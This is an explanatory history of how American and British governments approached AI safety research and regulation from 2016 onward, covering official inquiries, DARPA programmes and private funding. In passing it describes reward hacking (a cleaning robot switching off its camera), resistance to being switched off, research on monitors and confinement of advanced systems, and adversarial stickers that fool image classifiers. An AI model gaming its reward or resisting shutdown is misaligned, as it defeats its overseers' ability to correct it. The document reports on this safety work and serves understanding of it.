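# The role of governments in AI safety research and regulation in the late 2010s

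## Who built AI in the late 2010s, and what was being asked about governments

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the science and technology of machines that process information in sophisticated ways, such as to recognise faces, translate text or steer cars. Between about 2016 and 2020, private companies built the most capable AI systems, and few countries had laws specifically for AI. Governments paid for some of the research, held inquiries and published strategies. It was unclear whether they would also control how companies developed the technology, and a small group of scholars began to study that question.

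Most of the progress came from deep learning. Engineers feed large amounts of data to a many-layered network of simple computing units, and a training procedure adjusts the network until its answers are good, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, used deep learning to build AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, but in the spring of 2016 AlphaGo beat a world champion. According to Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), experts thought the win came about a decade early. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned the game by playing against itself, with no human games to copy.

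### Why the work sat in companies

Governments ran the programmes that produced nuclear weapons and the first satellites. AI research in the United States also relied on government money, most of which came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, from the 1960s to the 1990s. Much of DARPA's funding went to MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, at first with hardly any conditions. The Mansfield Amendment, part of the defence authorisation for 1970, then restricted the Pentagon to research with a direct and apparent military use. Officials cut AI budgets in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after the field fell short of what researchers had promised.

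When neural networks began to work well in the 2000s, companies funded them. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, traced the shift to speech recognition at Google, IBM and Microsoft; by 2012 Google had neural networks running on its Android phones. Leung notes that the US government never had much capacity of its own to invent AI, because it had always paid universities to do it. The shift to company funding changed who had the most say over the direction of the work.

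In 2017 Amazon spent $16.1 billion on research and development and Alphabet spent $13.9 billion. Leung compares these sums with $5.3 billion in the 2019 US federal budget for the National Science Foundation, DARPA and the Department of Transportation combined. None of these figures is for AI alone. The company totals cover all their research and development. Leung's main text describes the $5.3 billion as investment in autonomous and unmanned systems, but a footnote describes it as the three bodies' combined budget.

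The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), a briefing for the US Congress, makes a narrower comparison. American technology companies invested an estimated $20–30 billion in AI in 2016, while the Pentagon's unclassified AI spending for that fiscal year was just over $600 million. That would make the companies' spending 33 to 50 times as large. But the Pentagon figure leaves out classified projects and every civilian agency, and the Pentagon had no separate budget line for AI. The Army's share, for example, was listed under headings such as Ground Robotics. Companies and agencies also disagreed about what counted as AI, which can change the comparison greatly. Leung cites another figure for private AI investment in 2016, an annual rate of about $2.4 billion, which is roughly a tenth of the estimate given to Congress and only four times the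 Pentagon's spending. Companies were spending more than the Pentagon, but it is unclear how much more.

Capability was concentrated too. Leung names seven companies (Google, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Baidu) that were far ahead of every other institution. Universities still did much of the science, and seven of the ten largest contributors to the NIPS research conference in 2017 were universities, though Google contributed more than any of them. However, according to a description of a talk by Leung, quoted in *Governing AI* (Creighton, 2018), companies were the only prominent organisations that openly aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person.

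A government in this position had to steer AI through policy levers, the legal powers and budgets that let a state influence research, development or use, rather than by giving orders to its own laboratories. The obvious lever is regulation. Jessica Cussins, a policy specialist, named two others in *Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2018 podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Governments choose which research to fund, and as customers they can set standards for the AI they buy. They also needed the AI that companies were building. Some national security experts told the Congressional Research Service that companies were taking AI products 90% of the way to military use, so paying to duplicate that work would waste public money.

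### Kinds of risk and kinds of rule

AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems reliable, understandable and responsive to what people intend. AI governance is the wider set of norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. A safety researcher might look for a way to see why a neural network reached a decision, while someone working on governance would ask who could make a company use that method and who would check that it did. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, makes a similar distinction. Allan Dafoe, who directed the centre, wrote mainly about extreme risks from systems far more capable than those of 2018, but many of the agenda's questions also apply to ordinary products.

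AI can cause harm by accident, when a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, or through misuse, when a person uses a working system for a harmful purpose, such as forging a video of a politician. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that dividing harms into accidents and misuse leaves out the competitive pressure on developers. When the rewards go to whoever is first, each developer has a reason to skimp on testing, even if all of them would rather go slower.

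Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

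The difference matters to governments because each source of harm needs its own remedy. Better engineering prevents accidents, and limits on access or the threat of punishment deter misuse. Racing is harder to stop, because a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore wanted regulation and legal liability that would bind all competitors. They thought the biggest practical obstacle was that regulators lacked the money and expertise for the job. Racing between countries was even harder to stop, because no higher authority could impose rules on them.

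In 2018 most rules for AI were weak. Self-governance means rules that companies or researchers set for themselves without legal compulsion, such as the AI principles Google published that June. Soft law means principles, guidelines and standards that create expectations but that no court will enforce. Both governments and private bodies make soft law. For example, the G7's Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of AI, also from 2018, set out aims but was not legally binding.

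Under sectoral regulation, which has legal force, the body already responsible for a field regulates the AI used in it. A road safety agency deals with self-driving cars, for example, and a medical regulator with diagnostic software. In a briefing, the Congressional Research Service leaned towards this approach, suggesting that broad regulation of AI might be inappropriate but that Congress could adapt the law within sectors. Sectoral regulation doesn't cover a laboratory training a general-purpose system that nobody has yet put to a particular use, because the laboratory belongs to no sector. The same briefing called the lack of an independent body to develop and enforce AI safety standards perhaps the most immediate policy concern among analysts.

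Securitization, at the far end, means that a state treats a subject as a matter of national security, which opens the way to secrecy and state control. The state can then use tools such as export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or persons.

Whatever the form, lawmakers face a timing problem, also called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, they do not know what harms a technology will cause, and by the time they do, it is entrenched and hard to change. Dafoe described the first half of this problem in the Future of Life Institute podcast, saying that officials may design a rule around an older version of the technology and that the rule can be out of date by the time it takes effect. He still thought regulation was sometimes essential because of externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction, such as pollution.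 Where the harm stays local, towns or regions can try different rules and learn from one another. But most of AI's externalities seemed international to him, and at that level mistakes are more serious and there is little room for trial and error.

Cussins objected to the picture of slow governments chasing a fast technology. She said that people and institutions make decisions at every stage of AI research, and that ethics and policy can enter while they are designing a system. Her point about design is fair, and the problem would ease if technologists and officials talked more, but that does not help an official who has to decide this year whether to write a binding rule.

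### Dafoe's questions about the state

In 2018 researchers still did most basic AI work in the open, since publication brought them recognition. Dafoe thought this could change if people came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous, or as a strategic military or economic asset. The passage "Control, Closing, and Securitization" in his agenda sets out what scholars would then need to know.

Dafoe asked when the state would get involved, and when it should. A government might well get involved long before or long after it should. He also asked what legal and other tools a state could use, or was already using, to close off research and control AI companies. He asked how likely securitization was, and under what circumstances, by the time AI could radically change welfare, wealth or power. Finally, he asked how companies would view their own government's involvement and what options they would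 have for dealing with it.

Dafoe saw both benefits and risks in secrecy and state control. If a close race makes developers careless, keeping the leader's methods from its rivals may give developers more time to be cautious. But he warned that governments' mere belief in AI's great military or economic potential could shift leadership to states and start a massively funded race. Closing off research might therefore ease a race or intensify it, depending on who did it and how others interpreted it.

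The questions about governments were still open. Leung, then a researcher in Dafoe's group, told Creighton in August 2018 that the group did not yet have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term". A year later she made a forecast in her thesis, based on how the American state, companies and researchers had dealt with one another over three earlier technologies.

How much the world needed governments to do also depended on an unanswered technical question: how much it would cost to make an advanced system safe. Dafoe sorted opinions by that cost as a percentage of the cost of development. The percentages only roughly describe what people seemed to believe, since nobody had measured the actual cost.

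Suppose a system costs $100 million to develop. The easy view is that reliably preventing catastrophe would add 1–10% to that, or $1–10 million. A company could absorb this cost, and the government would have little to do beyond what it does for other products.

On the medium view the bill is 10–100%, or $10–100 million. A rival who skips the work now has a real advantage, and the outcome depends on incentives. Dafoe found four attitudes here:

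- Companies will pay anyway, because nobody wants to build a bridge that falls down. Government can mostly stand back.
- Companies will pay after a few accidents have led to lawsuits, consumer pressure or regulation. Government matters, but it arrives late.
- Incentives will never be quite right, and humanity will muddle through as it has with nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. Imperfect rules may be enough.
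- Profit, power and overconfidence will keep defeating caution. Someone would have to compel developers to spend money and time that they would not spend by choice.

On the hard view, safety costs more than the system itself, which in this example means over $100 million and perhaps far more. Dafoe compared it to building a rocket and spacecraft for a moon landing without a single test launch. No competitor could be expected to take that on voluntarily. Dafoe wrote that a steep trade-off between safety and performance might call for "more extreme solutions", which in practice would probably mean enforced delay or an agreement between states. He also allowed for people who did not know how hard safety would be.

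The second attitude on the list, that law will follow accidents, makes waiting look sensible. Dafoe noted in a footnote that this assumes recoverable accidents are likely enough to come before any irrecoverable ones. If that is false, a government that waits for evidence of harm gets it too late to use. If safety mostly requires time, say two years of work on a finished system before release, even a rich and well-meaning company may be unable to take that long while competitors are close behind.

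There were three main questions about governments. The first was when they would step in, whether before any harm, after a bad accident, or once AI looked like a military asset. The second was what means they would use, such as research grants, procurement standards, sectoral regulation or export controls. The third was how their involvement would affect self-governance by companies. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Dafoe wanted leading companies to set good norms first, with "other instruments" to follow for those that fell short, so that law would build on what the better companies already did. Cussins thought companies needed outside checks in any case, because their published principles left out some of the issues. If governments came to treat AI as a national security matter, they could go further than either Dafoe or Cussins had in mind and take over the decisions from companies.

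## The first official inquiries and public money for safety research, 2015 to 2020

On 12 October 2016 the White House and a committee of the British House of Commons each published a report on AI. Both reports advised against a general law on AI for the time being and recommended closer attention to AI safety. Neither included a budget for this work. Over the next few years American agencies paid for research on explaining, testing and hardening AI systems, while private donors paid for most of the work on controlling systems far more capable than those that existed at the time.

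### The White House reports

The Obama administration began its inquiry in May 2016, two months after AlphaGo's win. On 3 May, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, announced a working group with members from twenty departments and agencies, including Transportation, Defense and the CIA. The office also held public workshops, including one on safety and control in Pittsburgh on 28 June. In June it asked the public for written comments and received 161. According to a timeline shown at the HPC User Forum, a supercomputing group, officials started drafting their policy report in May, before any comments arrived.

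That report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), contains 23 recommendations. The White House uses the council to coordinate science policy across agencies. The council's subcommittee for computing research, NITRD, published a companion document the same day as the report. This document, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, sets priorities for federally funded research.

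The officials based their approach to regulation on products and the agencies already responsible for them. They said an agency should consider both the risks AI adds to a product and those it removes, because software that crashes a car in one situation may prevent a crash in another. The agency can keep existing rules if they already deal with the risk, but should adapt them if they don't. Where the new rules would raise costs or delay useful products, it should look for cheaper ones that protect people equally well.

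Drones were one of their examples. In August 2016, a new Federal Aviation Administration rule first allowed widespread commercial flights of drones under 55 pounds. A licensed operator had to keep the drone in sight, fly by day, stay below 400 feet and avoid flying over people. The agency planned to relax these limits as flight data showed how to do so safely. One answer to the timing problem is to start with a strict rule like this and loosen it as evidence comes in. The agency could do this because it had legal authority over every commercial flight from the start. No agency had comparable authority over the training of a general-purpose AI system.

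The approach also depended on agencies understanding the technology, and the officials knew that many did not. They recommended putting technical experts in senior positions and borrowing staff from universities. Research capacity varied widely between agencies. The National Institutes of Health had a research budget of more than $30 billion, while the Department of Labor had $14 million.

The officials wrote that most commenters thought broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time. The commenters were not a random sample, and many worked for technology companies or their trade bodies, but the most worried respondents took the same position in their submissions. *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016), an early reaction from the robotics news site Robohub, noted that the White House had left most of the bigger questions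 to future legislators.

### The argument that long-term fears need no separate policy

Officials also considered the fear that AI might one day exceed human intelligence and escape human control. They gave a fair account of the scenario, in which a sufficiently intelligent system designs a better one, and so on, until people can no longer understand or control the result. They concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

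They reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The best way to prepare would be to work on existing security, privacy and safety problems and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities, and that work would be worth doing even if the fears were not.

This is right for some kinds of research. A method for seeing why a neural network made a decision helps a doctor using a diagnostic program today, and it might help someone check a far more capable system later. Other measures make sense only if the fears are at least partly right. Confining a system that is trying to get out, for example, is of little use to a hospital or a car maker, so a government guided only by present problems would fund little research on it. The officials partly conceded this by adding research on longer-term capabilities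 to their list. The value of that addition depends on how much of the research the government pays for.

The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that AI with a person's full range of abilities was at least decades away. John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, wrote in the covering letter that such AI was very unlikely within 20 years. But in a survey cited in the council's report, half of AI researchers thought it at least 50% likely by 2040, which was 24 years away. A footnote also mentioned a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss.

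Barack Obama expressed a similar view in an interview with *Wired* that autumn. As quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, he thought it somewhat prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". He added that if it was three or five decades away, later generations would see it coming and work out what to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that had worked on the long-term problem for years, called the policy recommendations on the subject reasonable.

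Three of the 23 recommendations deal with monitoring AI progress: the working group should track milestones and report to senior officials, the government should follow progress in other countries, and industry should tell the government how AI is progressing and whether a milestone is near. Researchers at the workshops had suggested milestones to look for. One was a robot that could do the full range of household cleaning as well as a person, and another was a single method that could replace several specialised ones. The most popular was transfer learning, where a system applies what it learned on one task to another. For example, a program trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

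Large language models reached something very like that last milestone within a few years. The problem was that the recommendation to industry was only a request, which companies could ignore. Officials noted that most basic AI research was still public and that competition might push commercial laboratories towards secrecy and make monitoring harder, but they did not propose a duty to report if that happened.

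### What researchers asked for

The workshop in Pittsburgh gave safety researchers a direct route into the report. Several speakers referred to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Its first author, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, spoke there in person. The White House reprinted the paper's list of five problems, all of which involve a cleaning robot:

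- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean the room.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** It has to tell rubbish from somebody's lost phone, but it can't ask a person about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** It should experiment with mopping techniques, though never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
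- **Distributional shift.** Habits it learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

In each of these cases, the robot does what its training rewards, and its designers have failed to anticipate something. The robot does not need to hate people or be conscious for this to happen. The White House officials described such a system as deep but narrow and wrote that researchers were making slow progress on giving machines common sense.

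MIRI published extracts from the written comments. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, proposed four topics that were ready for funding. Two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, also appear on the list above. The others were interruptibility, which means a system has no incentive to resist being switched off, and value learning, which means inferring what people want from their behaviour, even though it isn't always rational.

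Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute asked for more public funding because profitable AI pays for more AI research, but not for research on wider implications, safety and ethics that falls outside the companies' interests. Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, thought public money could help researchers work on value alignment early, before serious problems occurred. Andrew Critch of MIRI was more concerned about how researchers were trained. People in computer security spend much of their time trying to break their own systems. Machine learning had advanced by building things and seeing what happened, which Critch thought was a bad habit to carry into the development of very powerful systems.

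In 2016, MIRI's director, Nate Soares, who was among the people most worried about AI, recommended against broad regulation because experts were so uncertain and AI could do so much good in the near future. He asked for technical research and, in the longer run, incentives for companies and countries to cooperate instead of racing.

Others rejected the worry itself. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce thought fears of rogue AI rested on the mistaken idea that machines could become sentient. That is a poor reply to the people Day was answering, since Soares said explicitly in his submission that the concern was not consciousness but systems that pursue their programmed goals too well when those goals are not quite what anyone intended.

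The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, was sceptical of superintelligence but wanted a funded discipline of AI safety engineering. Its representative, Stephen Smith, also suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decision-making in some settings, such as financial trading, so that people could supervise it.

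The government took up much of the research agenda. In Recommendation 19, officials asked AI and safety professionals to work towards a mature field of safety engineering, much as the AAAI had wanted. They compared AI with older engineering fields, which began as crafts based on intuition and later acquired theory, trained professionals and accepted methods. Aircraft and bridge builders know how to assemble a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, and AI developers could learn from them. But the recommendation is addressed to the professions and includes no task or budget for any federal agency. None of the 23 recommendations includes Smith's speed limits or Soares's incentives for companies to cooperate.

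The research plan went further, making safety and security the fourth of its seven strategies. It lists reasons AI is hard to make safe: environments have too many possible states to test, systems may keep learning after release, programmed goals may differ from intended ones, and people react to machines in varied ways. It calls for investment in explanation, trust, testing methods, resistance to attack, and long-term safety.

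The 2016 federal plan has one paragraph on long-term safety, which concerns systems that might rewrite their own software. It calls for research on monitors that check whether a system still behaves as its designers intended, ways of confining a system during evaluation, value learning, and values that provably survive self-modification. This was remarkable in a federal document at the time, as few computer scientists worked on such questions. However, the plan set objectives only for the government as a whole and left each agency to choose its own programmes, so an agency could follow it closely without funding any of this research.

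The next two administrations updated the plan and kept safety and security as one of its strategies. NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) came out under Donald Trump, alongside the American AI Initiative, and the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) came out under Joe Biden.

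### Britain considers a standing commission

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened its inquiry into robotics and AI in March 2016. Like the Americans, the MPs heard from people who studied extreme risks. The witness list in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for 24 May includes a joint written submission from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and two other groups.

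Much of the evidence concerned how to test machines that keep learning. Ordinary software doesn't change its behaviour once it is in use, so engineers can check it before release. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, told the committee that nobody had a clear way to verify autonomous systems whose behaviour changes over time. Michael Osborne, an Oxford machine-learning researcher, explained that this was partly because researchers had concentrated on getting slightly better scores on well-defined tasks and had treated understanding the resulting algorithms as a secondary goal.

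The committee used AlphaGo to illustrate this. In one game against Lee Sedol, the program made a move so unusual that commentators thought it had malfunctioned, but it went on to win. Nobody could fully explain the move afterwards. That is harmless in a board game, but a patient may want a better explanation for a course of treatment. The MPs and the White House officials also discussed photo software that had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas. The White House officials pointed out that the software had scored well on ordinary tests but failed on rare cases that no one had thought to look for.

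Witnesses disagreed about when to regulate. Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory argued that people trust airlines partly because of strict rules and thorough accident investigations. The Law Society warned that courts develop the law only after something has gone wrong, which is expensive and stressful for the people affected. But the trade body techUK said that regulating too early could stifle innovation and make Britain lose its position. Rob Buckingham, a robotics director at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, wanted open testing in Britain first, and rules once people knew more about the problems.

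The committee favoured waiting, calling it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations". Unlike the White House, it wanted a permanent body to decide when that changed, and proposed a Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would include lawyers, philosophers, social scientists, engineers, companies, charities and members of the public. It would write principles for AI and advise ministers on any regulation needed to limit the technology's progress.

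The extreme-risk researchers had asked for something close to this, modelled on the inquiry that Mary Warnock led into the ethics of in vitro fertilisation in the early 1980s. Nesta, an innovation foundation, preferred a body with powers like those of the former Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. Nesta's chief executive, Geoff Mulgan, had said that it was nobody's job to work out what needed to be done. A standing commission has an advantage over a one-off report because it can revise its conclusions as the technology changes. The committee's version would still have depended on ministers to act on its advice.

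In HuffPost UK's *Government Accused Of Failing To Prepare For Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, Tania Mathias, the committee's interim chair, said that companies' own work on ethics did not absolve the government of its responsibilities. The committee had reason to doubt that ministers would follow through. In March 2015 the government promised a leadership council for robotics, but after an election it never set one up. When the committee asked why, officials replied that things had moved on.

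Ministers did not create the standing commission either. The government responded to the MPs' report on 16 January 2017 (UK Parliament, *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*). The next day, two leaders of a joint project on data governance, quoted by the Royal Society (2017), welcomed the government's indication that it would draw on expert advice about principles and regulation. Their project was already under way when the MPs reported, as the Royal Society (2016) had said that October. When an MP later asked in a written parliamentary question whether the White House recommendations applied to Britain, the business department pointed to the same work. By 2018 the government had three newer bodies instead of the commission: an Office for Artificial Intelligence inside government, an advisory AI Council, and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

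The House of Lords then began its own inquiry, appointing a committee in June 2017 under Tim Clement-Jones that took evidence from 280 witnesses over nine months, according to the law firm Covington. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018), published on 16 April, rejected blanket regulation of AI for the time being because existing regulators understood their own sectors best. Another law firm, Cooley (2018), which had given evidence to the inquiry, thought this was perhaps the most significant conclusion for manufacturers. The report also proposed five principles for a voluntary code across all sectors, including that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), which announced the report, presented ethics as an economic advantage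 for Britain as well as a safeguard.

The Lords committee's main legal worry was that existing law may not settle who is liable when an AI system gives bad advice or makes a harmful decision. The UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) followed in June. According to WiredGov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report*, ministers expected the three new bodies to consult the Law Commission on liability where appropriate. Ministers were wary of demanding too much transparency, because it might deter development and was prohibitively difficult in some cases, such as deep learning.

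That last point shows how regulation depends on research. If nobody can explain what a deep-learning system does, a law that requires an explanation amounts to a ban on using it. With better methods for explaining these systems, the same law might cost companies little. In early 2021 ministers were still exchanging letters with Clement-Jones about progress. In the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they accepted the peers' warning that there was no room for complacency.

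### Public programmes for explaining and testing AI

The American government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified research in AI-related technologies in 2015, and expected to spend $1.2 billion in 2016. Only a small part of this went to safety, and official figures did not list that part separately. White House officials argued for spending more on basic research, because a company that does such work pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone. The federal research plan directed money towards subjects that industry was unlikely to fund.

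The Pentagon's DARPA ran the best-known programmes. It announced Explainable AI in August 2016, two months before the White House reports, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to build systems that could explain their outputs to users without losing much accuracy. Eleven teams developed the systems. Some changed how neural networks learn so that people could understand their internal features. Some used types of model that are easier to interpret, and others built a simpler model to imitate a network without examining its internal workings. One team, at Oregon State University, received $6.5 million over four years.

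The programme tested explanations on people as well as on machines, which was unusual then. Users in these experiments generally preferred systems that explained their decisions. In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning, the programme's first manager, and colleagues reported that explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and that they could be a burden to read. No single type of explanation suited every user and task. The teams produced a public collection of software and a large literature. They did not make large neural networks understandable in general, and an explanation that convinces a user may still misdescribe what the network computed.

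Assured Autonomy, which DARPA announced in 2017, addressed the problem of checking machines that learn, which Innovate UK had described to the MPs. Its teams combined mathematical checks on a neural network before use with monitors that watch it in operation. In one set of tests, a neural network used camera images to steer an aircraft along a runway, and separate software stepped in when the aircraft strayed too far from the centre line. This software only has to compare the aircraft's position with where it should be, so it can work without analysing the network. That makes the method practical for vehicles, where engineers can write down what counts as unsafe. It is much harder to apply to a system that gives advice or writes software, because nobody has a complete list of the ways it could do harm.

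In 2019 DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme on deliberate attacks against AI systems. Researchers had shown that a few well-placed stickers could make an image classifier misread a stop sign. They kept proposing defences, which other researchers soon broke. GARD looked for better defences and built shared tests for comparing them. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the teams. At the end of 2021 the programme released its test platform, data and training materials to the public. It did not find a defence that works against all attacks, but the better tests exposed defences that only appeared to work.

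In 2019 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds university research, and Amazon announced that each would provide up to $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI, including bias, explanation and accountability. Single grants ranged from $750,000 to $1.25 million and paid for university work on detecting and reducing bias in areas such as health care and language technology. The NSF chose the recipients without Amazon's involvement. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, objected in *Nature* that year that companies were gaining too much influence over research into their own conduct. Amazon was then selling face recognition software that critics had accused of bias. Excluding Amazon from the selection reduced the risk of favouritism, but the NSF had still let the company help decide which subject deserved a special fund.

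DARPA's AI Next campaign, announced in September 2018, was far larger, at more than $2 billion over several years. Its main purpose was to make AI more capable, with systems that reason about context, learn from fewer examples and use less power. Its goals also included robustness and resistance to deception, and GARD was part of it. The campaign also covered office work, such as vetting people for security clearances. Most of the money was for general AI research, so counting the full $2 billion as safety funding would make the Pentagon look like the world's largest funder of AI safety.

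### Who paid for research on controlling advanced AI

None of these federal programmes focused mainly on AI systems that might outperform people at most things and act against their developers' wishes. Private donors were the first to fund that research. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, with further support from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The projects included teaching machines human values, making their reasoning visible and studying AI's effects on jobs. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre led by Bostrom.

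That whole round was about the size of Oregon State's single award from DARPA, and roughly 0.6% of federal spending on AI research that year. It mattered because almost nobody else was funding AI safety research. Open Philanthropy soon became a much larger donor. It gave about $5.5 million in 2016 to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and in 2017 it committed $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. The OpenAI grant supported the whole laboratory, so, as with AI Next, it is unclear how much went to safety.

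The two kinds of research overlap. Work on explaining image classifiers might help someone understand a more advanced system, and reward hacking can affect a simple cleaning robot as well as an imagined superintelligence. Although the council had argued that present and future risks called for nearly the same policies, its agencies funded the research that served present needs. For several years, no large federal programme acted on the research plan's paragraph on long-term safety.

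### Whether public money steered the field

Governments have steered computing before. The research plan gives the example of a modest DARPA programme for software assistants that learn from experience. DARPA encouraged its researchers to commercialise the work, and they founded a company called Siri in 2007. Apple bought it in 2010 and used the technology in a mass-market product.

DARPA made explanation and robustness recognised fields of safety research, and "XAI" became a common label even for work unconnected to the agency. Universities used its contracts to train students, some of whom then joined companies. Maintaining shared tests like those GARD built is also a natural task for a government, since no company gains much by doing it for everyone else.

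However, most of the research agenda came from outside government. Google employees were among the main writers of the list of safety problems that the White House reprinted. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential method for training systems from human judgements, and companies later used versions of it to make language models follow instructions. Federal grants could fund the development of better tests, but they could not require companies to run them. The grants also did not determine which large models companies would build or how much testing they would do before release.

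Public money widened the range of methods available but had little influence on what the leading companies built. This was roughly the intent of the research plan, which directed agencies to fund subjects that industry neglected. To steer companies more strongly, a government would have needed to attach conditions to something they wanted, such as permission to sell a product or a large public contract.

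### Later public grants, 2023 to 2026

After 2022, governments began to fund research closer to what private donors had started. In February 2023 the NSF announced Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme of up to $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy, which had supported the subject when government would not, shared the cost. Applicants had to show how a learning system would meet its safety requirements, including in conditions its designers had not expected. The first round gave $10.9 million to 11 projects.

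In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk research, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees for AI used in critical settings. The same year, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, opened an £8.5 million grant scheme for research on how society could withstand the risks of AI.

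In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making advanced AI systems behave as people intend. It began with £15 million from public bodies, companies and charities, including the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each and for computing time. By February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft joined, the fund had grown to £27 million and had chosen about 60 projects in eight countries. The total is around five times the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round, before allowing for inflation. Some of the money comes from the companies whose systems the research is meant to make safe, so Benkler's objection to the Amazon grants applies here too, although a fund with many contributors depends less on any one.

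The American government returned to the subject in July 2025, when the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness. Bostrom's institute, which closed in 2024, had asked for public money in 2016 to study how to interrupt and oversee advanced systems.

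## The argument over when to regulate and in what form, 2016 to 2019

After the official inquiries of 2016 recommended waiting to regulate AI, entrepreneurs, computer scientists and lawyers argued for the next three years about whether waiting was safe. A few also worked out how a regulator might operate when its staff knew less about AI than the companies did. No country built such a regulator in the 2010s, but similar ideas appeared in American bills in the 2020s.

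### Musk's appeal to the governors

On 15 July 2017 Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX and had helped to found OpenAI, spoke to a meeting of American state governors in Rhode Island. He had said in 2014 that he was inclined to favour some regulatory oversight of AI, and now he wanted it "pronto", as Morris (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face as a Civilization’*. Musk argued that AI threatened civilisation as a whole, which car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food had never done, and that "by the time we are reactive with AI regulation, it's too late".

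He gave the example of a system that raises the value of defence investments by using hacking and fake news to start a war. Hacking is already illegal, but punishing someone for it afterwards would not undo the war.

Musk also argued that if one company pauses to check that its system is safe, its shareholders will ask why a competitor is moving faster. In his view, only a regulator could make "all the teams in the game" pause together. This argument does not depend on AI threatening civilisation, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe later applied it to self-driving cars.

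John Hickenlooper, the governor of Colorado, said he had thought about Musk's warning more than anything else he heard that weekend. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, where the Uber test car killed a pedestrian eight months later, had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations. He was surprised that anyone would regulate "before we know exactly what we're dealing with", KPBS (2017) reported.

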